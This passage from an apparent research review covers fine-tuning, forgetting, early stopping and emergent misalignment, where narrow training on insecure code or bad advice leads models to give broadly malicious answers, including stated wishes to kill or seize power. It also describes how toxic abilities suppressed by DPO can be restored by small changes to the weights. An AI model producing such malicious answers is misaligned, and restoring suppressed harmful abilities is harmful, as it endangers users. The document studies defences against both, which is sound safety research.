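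Researchers also disagree about whether larger models forget less. Forgetting fell with size in Bethune and colleagues' experiments, but Shenfeld and colleagues found the same trade-off in Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights trained with SFT on science questions.

### When an early checkpoint is better

While the task is still improving and other abilities are declining, stopping gives up further task accuracy to preserve those abilities. How favourable this trade-off is depends on the task. In Shenfeld and colleagues' SFT runs on science questions and tool use, models with moderate accuracy kept some of their other abilities, and the losses grew rapidly as accuracy approached its highest levels. A developer who can accept slightly less than the best accuracy on these tasks could avoid much of the loss. In mathematics, even small gains came with a sharp loss. These were separate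 runs with different settings, not checkpoints of a single run, so they show the shape of the trade-off but not the training step at which it worsens sharply.

When further training no longer improves the target task but still erodes general capabilities, an earlier checkpoint is better. In the customer tasks of O'Neill and colleagues, IFEval scores often fell after the second epoch, and where the customer's own score only held steady, the later epochs brought no gain to offset that drop. Lin and colleagues may have had a similar case with DPO. They kept the model from the end of the first epoch because it had the lowest validation loss, although the checkpoint from halfway through that epoch had a slightly higher reward. If forgetting also increased with training in their run, the halfway checkpoint was better on both reward and general capabilities.

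Stopping early does not make up for training answers that are far from the model's own. In the digit experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues included intermediate checkpoints among the roughly 500 results for each method, and SFT with arbitrary labels still had a worse frontier than reinforcement learning.

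## Unwanted behaviour that spreads beyond the training task

Fine-tuning can also give a model behaviours that none of its training examples demonstrate. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on conversations in which a user asks for ordinary code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some answers expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment. A matched model trained on secure code did not behave this way.

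Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, though SFT on bad examples needed far fewer steps. Most other work on when the effect appears uses SFT. None of the experiments described below used preference pairs, so it is an open question whether DPO on a narrow set of bad pairs would have the same effect and, if so, at what stage of training.

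Emergent misalignment differs from a loss of refusals, so a developer who checks only for refusals can miss it. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, the insecure-code model refused 98.1 per cent of harmful requests, against 99.0 per cent for a secure-code model. But the insecure-code model scored 63.5 per cent on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, while the secure-code model scored 83.0 per cent.

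### Insecure code and twelve open models

Betley and colleagues based their best-known results on eight questions picked because the answers were interesting. About 20 per cent of the answers to those questions were misaligned, against 6 per cent for 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore wrote a broader test of 240 unfinished sentences on eight themes, including deception, power and harm. The sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", don't invite a harmful ending. A DeepSeek model trained on secure code completed that sentence by saying it would end the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code described making the person beg for their life at gunpoint.

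Each model completed every sentence three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. Because fine-tuning on almost anything can weaken a model's alignment a little, the researchers isolated the effect of the insecure code by subtracting the insecure-code model's average score from a secure-code model's. They counted a run as misaligned if the gap was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

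Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights, nearly all with two random seeds (a seed fixes a run's random choices). Only DeepSeek-V3.1 (gaps of 3.06 and 4.42 points) and Qwen3-235B (1.02 and 1.21) were misaligned in both runs. Three more models were misaligned in one of two runs. Larger models tended to have larger gaps, but they warn that the two largest effects, in DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o, may account for the correlation.

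The low rate for insecure code does not hold for emergent misalignment in general. When the same researchers trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned. In *BLOCK-EM*, a Llama model with only 8 billion weights gave misaligned answers to 40 per cent of a different set of test prompts after one epoch of training on bad financial advice.

### Learning the task before the harm

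For each of the seven misaligned runs, Schreiber and Goldstein worked backwards from the end of the single epoch to find the latest checkpoint at which the gap was not significant. They called this checkpoint safe. They then measured how much of the task the model had learned by that point:

$$\text{share learned} = \frac{C_0 - C_t}{C_0 - C_{\text{end}}}$$

Here $C_t$ is the security score of the code the model writes for held-out requests at step $t$, $C_0$ is the score before training and $C_{\text{end}}$ is the score at the end. The score falls as the model learns to write insecure code. A share of 100 per cent means the checkpoint's code was as insecure as the final model's.

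| Model | Run | Last safe step (of 40) | Share of task learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1 | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2 | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 2 | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1 | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 2 | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2 | 28 | 87.2% |

On average, the safe checkpoints had learned 93 per cent of the task, and five of the seven had learned at least 90 per cent. By step 8, DeepSeek-V3.1 had trained on only 1,024 of its 5,400 examples but had already learned nearly all of what it would learn about the task.

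The classical argument favours early stopping here. Every training example contains a security flaw, but none is directly about violence or power, so the task is the stronger pattern in the data.

No single stopping step would have worked for all seven runs. Stopping at step 24 would have been too late for both DeepSeek-V3.1 runs and the second Qwen3-235B run. The two Qwen3-235B runs differed only in their random seed, but the safe checkpoint had learned nearly the whole task in one and only three-quarters of it in the other.

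### When task and harm arrive together

Truthfulness fell in 13 of the code runs, while general alignment fell in seven. In 11 of the 13 runs where truthfulness fell, an earlier checkpoint had learned at least 93 per cent of the task, and 99 per cent on average, with no significant loss of truthfulness. Seven of these checkpoints came at step 31 or later, so in those runs truthfulness fell measurably only near the end of training.

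Early stopping failed in the other two runs. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the last safe checkpoint came at step 3, when the model had learned 5.9 per cent of the task. In one run of Llama-3.1-70B, it came at step 12, when the model had learned none of it. Every checkpoint that had learned to write insecure code to a useful degree had also become less truthful.

Schreiber and Goldstein use these cases to distinguish two ways of learning, which they treat as ends of a spectrum. In what they call solve-then-generalise learning, the model learns the narrow task first, and the behaviour spreads only with further training. In generalise-first learning, the model learns something broad, such as a tendency to deceive, and writes insecure code as one instance of it. The task and the unwanted behaviour then grow together, so no checkpoint has one without the other.

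The distinction describes what happened in a run, but a developer can't yet use it to predict the next one, because the same model trained on the same data can generalise differently with another seed. For both models where early stopping failed, it preserved truthfulness in a second run with a different seed. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base stayed truthful until step 20, by which point it had learned the whole task, and Llama-3.1-70B stayed truthful until step 32, by which point it had learned 93.2 per cent.

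There is also some reason to expect generalise-first learning to be common. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, compared models' representations of broad and narrow misalignment and found that the broad ones reach a lower loss and are more robust to disturbance. According to Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, the same work shows that broad misalignment needs smaller changes to the weights. If a small change is enough, a model could become broadly misaligned early in a run. But the lower loss could also push a model that had first learned the narrow task towards broad misalignment later.

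Early stopping failed most clearly in the medical runs. Schreiber and Goldstein trained the 12 models on reckless answers to patients' questions. Eleven had a checkpoint that was safe on the alignment test, always within the first four steps, while DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had none. By their safe checkpoints, the 11 models had completed between 4 and 72 per cent of the fall in training loss, and 39 per cent on average.

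These percentages are not directly comparable with those for code, because they measure progress in the loss instead of skill at the task. The medical models may have learned more of the task than the percentages indicate, but the safe checkpoints came so early that the models had probably not yet learned a large part of it.

Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the failure to the similarity between the training data and the test. Reckless advice to patients is a form of disregard for human safety, which is one of the test's eight themes, so the test may have partly detected the trained behaviour itself. Overlap is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on several kinds of bad data and asked it Betley and colleagues' original eight questions, which cover subjects such as boredom and dinner parties. About 4 per cent of its answers were misaligned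 after training on insecure code, compared with 20 per cent after bad medical advice and 25 per cent after bad legal advice.

Truthfulness held up better under medical training. Seven of the 12 models became less truthful, and four of the seven had a safe checkpoint after at least 90 per cent of the fall in loss. Schreiber and Goldstein report this as four out of six because they leave out the model with no safe checkpoint. They suggest that a medical school could use early stopping to train a model that writes convincing bad advice for students to correct but still marks their answers honestly. On their figures, though, such a model might stay truthful while becoming misaligned in other ways.

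### Slower training for GPT-4o

Schreiber and Goldstein had no checkpoints for GPT-4o, so they tried to create some by splitting the training data and fine-tuning on one part after another. Small parts produced no measurable change, and with large parts the transition happened between one checkpoint and the next.

Instead, they trained on all the data at 3 per cent of the default learning rate. The gap in alignment between the insecure-code and secure-code models fell by 76.5 per cent, from 2.38 points to 0.56, and the model kept 97.7 per cent of its skill at the task. If only the product of learning rate and steps mattered, this would be equivalent to stopping a run at the default rate after 3 per cent of its steps. The default rate may have been far higher than the task required.

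The result comes from a single learning rate, and some misalignment remained. The reduction may also be smaller than 76.5 per cent. In the main GPT-4o replication, the secure-code and insecure-code models scored 90.4 and 77.0 per cent on the same test. If those percentages use the same ten-point scale, the original gap was 1.34 points, and a gap of 0.56 would be a 58 per cent reduction. The researchers expect that with access to checkpoints they would have removed 95 to 100 per cent of the misalignment, but they infer this from the open models and did not test it.

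### How safe the safe checkpoints are

Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment can be prevented. For insecure code, their evidence is seven runs of five models. Five of the seven runs succeeded, which would be compatible with a true success rate of about 29 to 96 per cent even if the runs were independent. They are not independent, because four of them come from two models.

A gap that is not statistically significant may still be large. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base ended with a gap of 1.34 points, but the researchers counted it as not misaligned because the scores varied too much to rule out chance ($p = 0.205$). They counted Qwen3-235B as misaligned with a gap of 1.02. In the second DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run, the final gap of 2.29 points had a $p$-value of 0.010, which implies that a gap had to exceed about 1.7 points to be significant. If the test was no more precise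 at earlier steps, the safe checkpoint at step 36 could have been more misaligned than the finished Qwen3-235B.

Some checkpoints may also have looked safe by chance, because Schreiber and Goldstein used the same sentences to select each checkpoint and to judge its safety. In one Llama run, the insecure-code model scored as significantly better aligned than the secure-code model, which is hard to explain except by chance. The test also uses far too few samples to detect rare harms.

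A checkpoint could be no worse than the secure-code model and still be unfit for release. With no special prompting, the secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned completions 22 per cent of the time. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that adversarial prompts could bring out misaligned behaviour in some early-stopped models.

### Earlier and later onsets in other experiments

A study by Arnold and Lörch (2025) supports the idea that misalignment comes late. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the study divides the change in a model's behaviour during this kind of training into phases. Changes in alignment made up only about 3 per cent of the total, and alignment deteriorated last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked.

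In *Emergent Misalignment*, an ICLR workshop paper, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) found a much earlier onset. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and mathematical questions, using a clean, a mildly misaligned and a strongly misaligned data set for each subject. They saved a checkpoint every two steps and had GPT-4.1-mini score the answers out of 100 for hallucination (making up facts) and for malice.

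In the misaligned medical runs, hallucination rose sharply from step 2. Malice appeared at steps 14 to 16, within the first 3 to 4 per cent of training, and by step 20 it had reached 31 with the mild data and 47 with the strong data. In the mathematics runs, hallucination rose above 60 but malice stayed close to zero. Park and colleagues suggest that alignment training suppresses an existing tendency to make things up, which fine-tuning easily releases, whereas malice requires reversing that training more thoroughly.

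They propose using hallucination as an early warning, so that a developer can stop or correct the run before malice appears, but they did not test this. They report a lead of 18 to 22 checkpoints, or 36 to 44 steps, but malice began no later than step 16, so the lead can't be the time between the two onsets. Hallucination first rose about a dozen steps before malice began. In mathematics, a developer who relied on the warning would have stopped the run to prevent malice that never appeared.

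More hallucination may not be a sign of bad training data, either. Wang and colleagues report that hallucination increases with any amount of fine-tuning, benign or malicious, and they correct for this by subtracting the score of a model fine-tuned on secure code. Park and colleagues, however, report hallucination scores near zero throughout their runs on clean data.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Misalignment jumped as soon as the first stage began. About 40 examples of safe advice removed most of it, and the model then seemed harder to misalign a second time.

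That resistance depended on the length of the answers. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the second round of risky advice brought the misalignment back. When one data set seems to protect a model against another, the cause may therefore be a difference in style rather than in alignment. Rao and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier papers claimed, though they did reproduce the effect.

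Few findings hold across the experiments, which used different models, test questions and data sizes, but the training data matters a great deal in all of them. Models trained on insecure code tend to learn the task some time before they become misaligned, whereas models trained on bad medical or financial advice start to become misaligned almost at once. Early stopping therefore seems to work best where the link between the training task and the unwanted behaviour is least obvious.

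### Defences that change the training

A developer can alter training, rather than shorten it, so that the model learns the task without the wider behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues compared five ways of doing this but did not include early stopping. They used SFT to train Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights on insecure code and on bad medical, legal and security advice.

One way to limit this spread is to penalise KL divergence from the original model. Another is to penalise changes in the model's activations, but this had almost no effect on misalignment. A third, preventive steering, adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training. Because the added direction already produces the malice found in the training data, training puts less pressure on the weights to change towards it. The developer stops adding the direction after training. Inoculation prompting works similarly,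 but through text. During training, the developer uses a system prompt that describes the model as an evil assistant, then leaves it out when the model is in use.

The fifth method mixes ordinary helpful conversations into the training data. Kaczér and colleagues improved on random mixing by choosing conversations that a misaligned model would find much less likely than an aligned one. They ranked each conversation $d$ by the score

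$$s_d = \frac{\bar{L}_{\text{mis}}(d) - L_{\text{al}}(d)}{L_{\text{al}}(d) + \varepsilon}$$

where $L_{\text{al}}$ is the aligned model's loss on the answer, $\bar{L}_{\text{mis}}$ is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that keeps answers with an unusually low loss from dominating. If the aligned model's loss is 1.0 and the misaligned average is 1.5, the score is about 0.5. They left out refusals, which otherwise crowded the top of the ranking and made the trained model less coherent. None of the misaligned models used for the ranking had seen the data that the method was supposed to defend against.

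The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from the 7-billion-weight model. Lower is better for general questions, but a high percentage on training-task questions means that the model learned the behaviour in the training data.

| Defence | Code: general | Code: task | Medical: general | Medical: task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 51.6% | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| KL penalty | 0.4% | 25.7% | 1.6% | 35.8% |
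| Preventive steering | 0.1% | 51.3% | 0.2% | 29.7% |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.9% | 53.2% | 9.8% | 52.5% |
| Selected conversations (5%) | 0.3% | 52.8% | 1.5% | 52.4% |

With the selected conversations, the model learned the medical task completely, and its general misalignment fell by more than 90%. Early stopping did not come close to this result in Schreiber and Goldstein's medical runs, though the models and tests were different and each figure in the table comes from a single run. The result also fits the earlier finding that mixing in a little pretraining data prevents much of the forgetting.

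The KL penalty, which resembles early stopping in some settings, reduced misalignment but could also stop the model from learning the task. On an artificial task in which arithmetic signs had swapped meanings, the model learned nothing with the penalty, while ordinary SFT reached 30 to 38 per cent. The penalty did not hinder learning on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 66 to 91 per cent without preventive steering, but fell to 38 per cent with the steering strength used in the main experiments.

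Results for inoculation prompting vary with the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that the technique greatly reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini and a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. Kaczér and colleagues also found it effective at 32 billion weights, but much less so at 7 billion. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that both inoculation prompting and mixing in benign data can leave misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Low misalignment rates on standard questions may therefore overstate the protection these methods give.

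*BLOCK-EM* describes a more targeted penalty. Its developers, Ustaomeroglu and Qu, used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into many distinct features. They looked for features that changed when a model became misaligned. They kept 20 that could cause misalignment in the original model when strengthened or weakened, and could reduce it in the misaligned model when pushed the other way. For a feature $k$ that rises with misalignment, the added loss is

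$$\lambda\,\max\big(0,\; z_k^{\theta} - z_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2$$

where $z_k^{\theta}$ and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ are the feature's strength in the model being trained and in the original model, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. For features that fall with misalignment, the subtraction is the other way round. A feature can move freely in the harmless direction, and the penalty leaves all other features alone.

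*BLOCK-EM* reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93 per cent across six kinds of bad data in one epoch of SFT, although its features came from the financial data alone. Performance on the training task fell by a relative 4 per cent or so, and incoherent answers increased by 2.7 percentage points. This was a better trade-off than a KL penalty, inoculation prompting or steering gave. Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not compare the method with early stopping or mixed-in conversations, so no experiment has compared the best of these defences with one another.

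When they trained for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. It still returned when they froze every layer after the penalised one, so the later layers were not simply undoing the penalty's effect. The misalignment disappeared when they restored the original model's activations at the penalised layer while the model wrote its answers. Their best explanation is that training had changed the earlier layers to produce the same behaviour through other features at that layer.

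Kaczér and colleagues mention a similar weakness in the KL penalty. Soligo and colleagues found that a model trained with the penalty became broadly misaligned after a little more training without it. Both defences therefore seem to hold the behaviour back only while training stays within certain limits. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found new features in the relapsed model and added them to the original 20. Misalignment then stayed consistently lower than before in a fresh run of several epochs.

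## Whether suppressed abilities survive inside the model

If a shop fine-tunes its assistant on English conversations and it stops writing French, the assistant may still understand French but no longer produce it (suppression), or it may have lost the representations that French depends on (erasure). Output-based measures of forgetting, such as Kalajdzievski's, can't distinguish the two. Experiments on model internals suggest that suppression often comes first and that erasure takes longer, sometimes far longer.

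One way to test whether an ability survives is to retrain the model on part of what it seems to have forgotten. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), researchers trained a model on one set of facts about fictional people and then on another. Its accuracy on the first set fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent within 150 steps. They then retrained it for one epoch on half of the first set and tested it on the other half. Because the retraining left out the tested facts, any that the model recalled must have survived. The researchers concluded that the model had not lost the knowledge.

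Retraining on the forgotten material itself gives weaker evidence that the ability survived, because the model may be learning it afresh. The speed of relearning is informative only when compared with that of a model that never had the ability.

### An artificial language with half its rules deleted

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured suppression and erasure separately by training small models on an artificial language whose grammar was completely known. Each sequence starts as one of 24 symbols. In each of four rounds, rules replace every symbol with a pair of symbols, producing 16 tokens by the end. The model receives only these tokens.

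In the main experiment, each symbol can be replaced by any of six pairs at each level. The six pairs are synonyms, like "the kettle is faulty" and "the kettle doesn't work". No pair belongs to two symbols, so every sequence has exactly one derivation. With 15 replacements in each sequence, the grammar allows about 11 trillion sequences.

The researchers pretrained a model with 12.6 million weights on this language for a million steps. They then deleted three of the six rules for every symbol and continued training the model on sequences that used only the other three. The training was supervised, with no penalty for using a deleted rule and nothing new to learn. Every batch contained newly generated sequences, so the model could not overfit to a small set of repeated examples.

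Suppression was measured by generating 8,192 sequences from each checkpoint, working out their derivations and counting how often the model had used a deleted rule. Before fine-tuning, it had used one about half the time.

To measure erasure, they took a sequence $x$ that used only kept rules and replaced one pair in it with a deleted synonym, giving a sequence $x'$ with the same underlying symbol. They compared the model's activations just before it predicted the last token:

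$$q = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat h(x)\cdot \hat h(x')\big]$$

Here $\hat h$ is the list of $d$ activations, each rescaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one over the original sequences. A $q$ near 1 means that the model still treats the deleted pair as synonyms. The researchers also swapped in a symbol that was not a synonym, to show how low $q$ would fall if the model no longer recognised the synonym. They also trained a probe to identify symbols written with kept rules and tested it on symbols written with deleted ones.

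### Output changes long before representations do

The share of deleted rules in the model's output fell quickly from half to nearly zero. The similarity $q$ stayed close to 1 and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more steps. The same happened in grammars with eight and ten rules per symbol.

Between the two changes, the model could still use rules that it no longer produced. When the early part of a sequence contained deleted rules, the model still predicted the last token about as well as the grammar allows. In another test, Luo and colleagues gave the model the first half of a sequence, with deleted rules in about half of the positions, and let it write the rest. It nearly always continued correctly with kept rules. Much later in training, its continuations increasingly broke the grammar, but almost only when the first half contained deleted rules.

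Other researchers have recovered suppressed abilities by changing the prompt. Here, a prompt full of deleted rules did not lead the model to write them again, even while its representations of those rules were intact. Failing to find a prompt that restores an ability therefore does not prove that the ability has been erased.

Rules higher in the hierarchy took longer to suppress. The time was roughly proportional to $k^{\ell/2}$, where $k$ is the number of rules kept per symbol and $\ell$ is the level, counted from the tokens upwards. With three rules kept, the top level took about five times as long as the bottom one. Luo and colleagues suggest that this is because deleting a high-level rule changes the probability of any particular next token less, so the gradient that suppresses the rule is weaker. Their derivation strictly covers only the bottom level. A linear approximation of the model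 suppressed the higher rules more slowly than the real model did, so the classical picture of fixed features is incomplete even in this early phase.

### A steady push and accumulated noise

Luo and colleagues attribute the two speeds to two kinds of movement in the weights. Their optimiser, Adam, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at every step. A weight travels about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps if its updates keep pointing the same way, but only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$ if their direction varies at random from batch to batch, because random updates mostly cancel. After 10,000 steps, those distances are about $10{,}000\,\eta$ and $100\,\eta$.

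Moving a given distance $D$ therefore takes time $D/\eta$ under a steady push and $D^2/\eta^2$ under noise. Cutting the learning rate $\eta$ to a third makes the steady change take three times as long and the noisy change nine times as long.

Experiments with learning rates $\eta$ of 3 × 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻⁴ tested this prediction. The three curves for deleted rules in the output coincided when plotted against $\eta t$, while those for the representations coincided when plotted against $\eta^2 t$. This suggests that a steady gradient suppresses the rules in the output, while accumulated noise degrades the representations.

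Another possibility was that the continuing pressure against deleted rules eventually destroyed their representations. To test this, Luo and colleagues changed the loss to ignore any wrong token once it was about 3,000 times less likely than the model's top choice. The share of deleted rules in the output then stopped falling, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before.

This gives a lower learning rate an advantage that the classical argument does not predict, because that argument depends only on the product of rate and steps. At a third of the rate, the model takes three times as many steps to change its output by the same amount, but noise moves the weights about 42 per cent less far over those steps.

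An L2 penalty on distance from the pretrained weights, which resembles early stopping in linear regression, can also protect representations. In these experiments, it left the suppression of deleted rules unchanged but limited the later drift. With a strong enough penalty, the probe still worked almost perfectly at the end of the run, so a developer could train for a long time without erasing the unused rules.

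Weight decay, a common setting that pulls the weights towards zero, had the opposite effect. It moves the weights away from their pretrained values over roughly $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. If $\eta$ is 10⁻⁴ and $\lambda$ is 0.1, that is 100,000 steps. When weight decay was strong enough to act before the noise did, the representations disappeared in roughly $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps.

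### French, Turkish and computer code

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with natural language. They pretrained a 34-million-parameter model on documents in which each sentence was randomly in English or French, using machine translation to produce the missing versions. They then fine-tuned it on English alone. French disappeared from its output well before step 100.

To measure erasure, they compared the model's activations for normal sentences with those for the same sentences with their words shuffled. For French, the two became more alike only after about step 100, a sign that the model was becoming less able to process French sentences. Before then, a relevant French passage helped the model predict the English sentence that followed as much as an English passage did. By the end of fine-tuning, the French passage was almost no help.

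Retraining on both languages showed the same pattern. The model recovered its French almost immediately from the checkpoint at step 100, but from checkpoints at step 1,000 or later it needed nearly as much training as a model that had only ever learned English. Fine-tuning on French alone gave similar results, as did a version with English and Turkish, which share much less structure than English and French do.

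Even the slower change was fairly quick here. A hundred steps amounted to about 3.3 million tokens, which an ordinary fine-tuning run can easily exceed. The gap between suppression and erasure was also much narrower than in the artificial language. Luo and colleagues ran each kind of fine-tuning only once per language pair and tested the effect of the learning rate only in the artificial language, so the evidence that noise causes erasure is weaker for French.

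The evidence is weaker still for larger models. When the researchers fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on Python code that used only one style of indentation or one way of inserting values into text, they saw a similar separation only "in limited cases". All of these experiments also narrowed the training data, whereas Luo and colleagues replaced some grammar rules with new ones. Their model first fell back on whatever structure was unaffected, then slowly learned the new rules. Most fine-tuning data both leaves things out and adds something new, so it probably produces a mixture of these effects.

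### Old facts that come back without retraining

Fine-tuning on new facts can make a model lose old ones and then recover some of them without further training on them. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model on biographies of two groups of fictional people, A and B. Group A's answers, such as home towns, came from one half of the possible answers, and group B's came from the other half. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers came from group B's half.

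The model's recall of group A collapsed before it had learned the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined. When the new answers came from both halves, recall declined slowly without the initial collapse.

The collapse happens because questions of the same kind produce similar activations. While the model learns that the new home towns all come from one half of the list, each update pushes the activations for every home-town question in the same direction, including those for group A. The network also rescales its activations to a fixed length. If the part specific to one person has size $\sigma$ and the shared shift has size $s$, the specific part's share of that length is $\sigma/\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$. When the shift is three times as large as the specific part, this share drops from 1 to 0.32, and the model can no longer pick out the right town.

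Once the model has learned the new people individually, the shift also interferes with answers about them, so training reduces it and the old facts become readable again. Palit and colleagues confirmed this by subtracting the average change from the model's scores for group A's possible answers, after which the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

They found the same three phases when they fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model with a billion weights, on invented people with randomly chosen answers. When the new facts were instead about the manufacturers of real products, recall of the old facts never recovered. The type of product gives a clue to its manufacturer, so the shared shift may have stayed useful. Even then, the model still held most of the old facts, since removing the strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix brought them back. Removing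 a random direction did nothing.

A developer who tests an early checkpoint might therefore see the model at its worst. This drop resembles the temporary dip that Ren and colleagues saw in long training runs on mathematics solutions. The number of steps doesn't predict when the low point will come. In the biography experiments, the step at which it came varied by a factor of three when Palit and colleagues changed the learning rate and batch size, but accuracy on the new facts was always nearly the same at that point. A higher learning rate made the collapse deeper.

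Luo and colleagues attribute the slow decline to noise, while Palit and colleagues attribute it to interference, in which the representation of each old fact drifts towards the answers of the new facts it most resembles. Both explanations could be right for their own experiments, because Luo and colleagues' main fine-tuning data contained nothing new that could interfere. A lower learning rate would slow a decline caused by noise much more than one caused by interference, so it matters in practice which effect dominates in an ordinary run.

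### What DPO does to toxicity

No experiment has yet tracked suppression and erasure step by step during preference fine-tuning. The closest evidence compares models before and after DPO.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million weights, less toxic. Each training pair contained an ordinary and a toxic continuation of a Wikipedia sentence. On prompts designed to provoke abuse, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

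Each layer of the model has thousands of units. When the activations match a unit's pattern, the unit adds a fixed vector to them, which makes certain words more likely. The researchers had already identified toxic units, whose vectors make insults and obscenities more likely. After DPO, these vectors were almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to their original values (1 means the same direction). Small changes spread across earlier layers had shifted the activations so that they matched the toxic units' patterns less often.

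Similar weights don't guarantee similar behaviour, so Lee and colleagues also tested whether the ability to produce toxic text was still usable. A simple adjustment to a few of the existing weights raised the toxicity score to 0.458, close to its level before DPO, so DPO had bypassed the ability without removing it.

This run was stopped early, when the validation loss stopped improving after about 6,000 of the 24,576 pairs, or roughly 1,500 steps. The experiment therefore does not show whether a longer run would have erased anything. The learning rate was 10⁻⁶, a hundredth of Luo and colleagues' usual rate. If noise followed the same law here, a given amount of drift would take 10,000 times as many steps, but this is only a rough guide because the models and losses are so different.

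Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, repeated the work on four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) and found the original explanation incomplete. In each pre-DPO model, they set selected units to their average post-DPO activations. If lower activation of toxic units explained the whole effect, changing the 256 most toxic units should have reduced toxicity as much as DPO did.

| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Only the 256 most toxic units changed | All units that moved away from toxicity changed |
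|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The most toxic units accounted for between 2.5 and 24 per cent of the reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts in very many units. Slightly more than half moved away from toxicity and the others moved towards it, so the reduction was a net effect.

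This revises the explanation of how DPO works but supports the view that the ability survives. Yang and colleagues describe the harmful abilities as "merely thinly masked" and expect that small disturbances almost anywhere in the network could bring them back. They infer this from how small and widespread the changes are, whereas Lee and colleagues actually restored the behaviour.

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) examines a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model after pretraining, after SFT, after DPO and in its final form. The direction in the activations that represents valence, or how good or bad something is, hardly changed between these versions, but the model's choices began to depend on it only during DPO. DPO therefore seems able to connect an existing representation to behaviour as well as disconnect one.

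### Keeping abilities and removing them

Stopping early helps keep wanted abilities recoverable, though it may not keep them in use. In the bilingual experiment, the model had already stopped writing French by step 100, so a customer would have noticed no difference between that checkpoint and a much later one. But the researchers found a difference when they retrained the model, and an early checkpoint is a better starting point if the shop later wants its assistant to answer in French again.

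This advantage declines gradually. In the artificial language, relearning took longer the later it began, even while the representations were still intact, because training kept making the deleted rules less likely, leaving more suppression to undo. Between suppression and erasure, the model relearned rules at the upper three levels faster than a new model could learn them. After erasure, it was faster only at the top level. These relearning times come from a single run.

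The same persistence is a problem when the ability is unwanted. A model that has stopped producing toxic text may still have everything it needs to produce it, and someone who can change its weights may be able to restore the behaviour with little effort. Stopping fine-tuning early leaves more of the unwanted ability intact than training for longer.

Training for longer is not a reliable way to remove an unwanted ability. If noise is what erodes the ability, it will also damage any other representation that the fine-tuning data doesn't help to maintain, including French. An L2 penalty that pulls the weights towards their pretrained values would protect both the unwanted ability and French.

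Methods designed to remove knowledge can also fail to remove it fully. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes a small test in which researchers edited a model to suppress a secret it had memorised. The secret stayed suppressed during training on other text from the same domain, but came back within one to three steps of training on the secret itself. The unedited model needed two steps in the same test, so the edits gave almost no protection against this training. A probe could read the secret perfectly from the edited model all along.

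According to *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), accuracy and perplexity are not enough to show that a model has forgotten something, because small changes near the output can ruin its scores while leaving the underlying features intact. The researchers found one case of seemingly irreversible forgetting that did not severely damage the rest of the model, so targeted erasure may be possible. They identified it by testing the model's answers and measuring how far its representations had moved.

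## How new behaviour shows up inside the model during training

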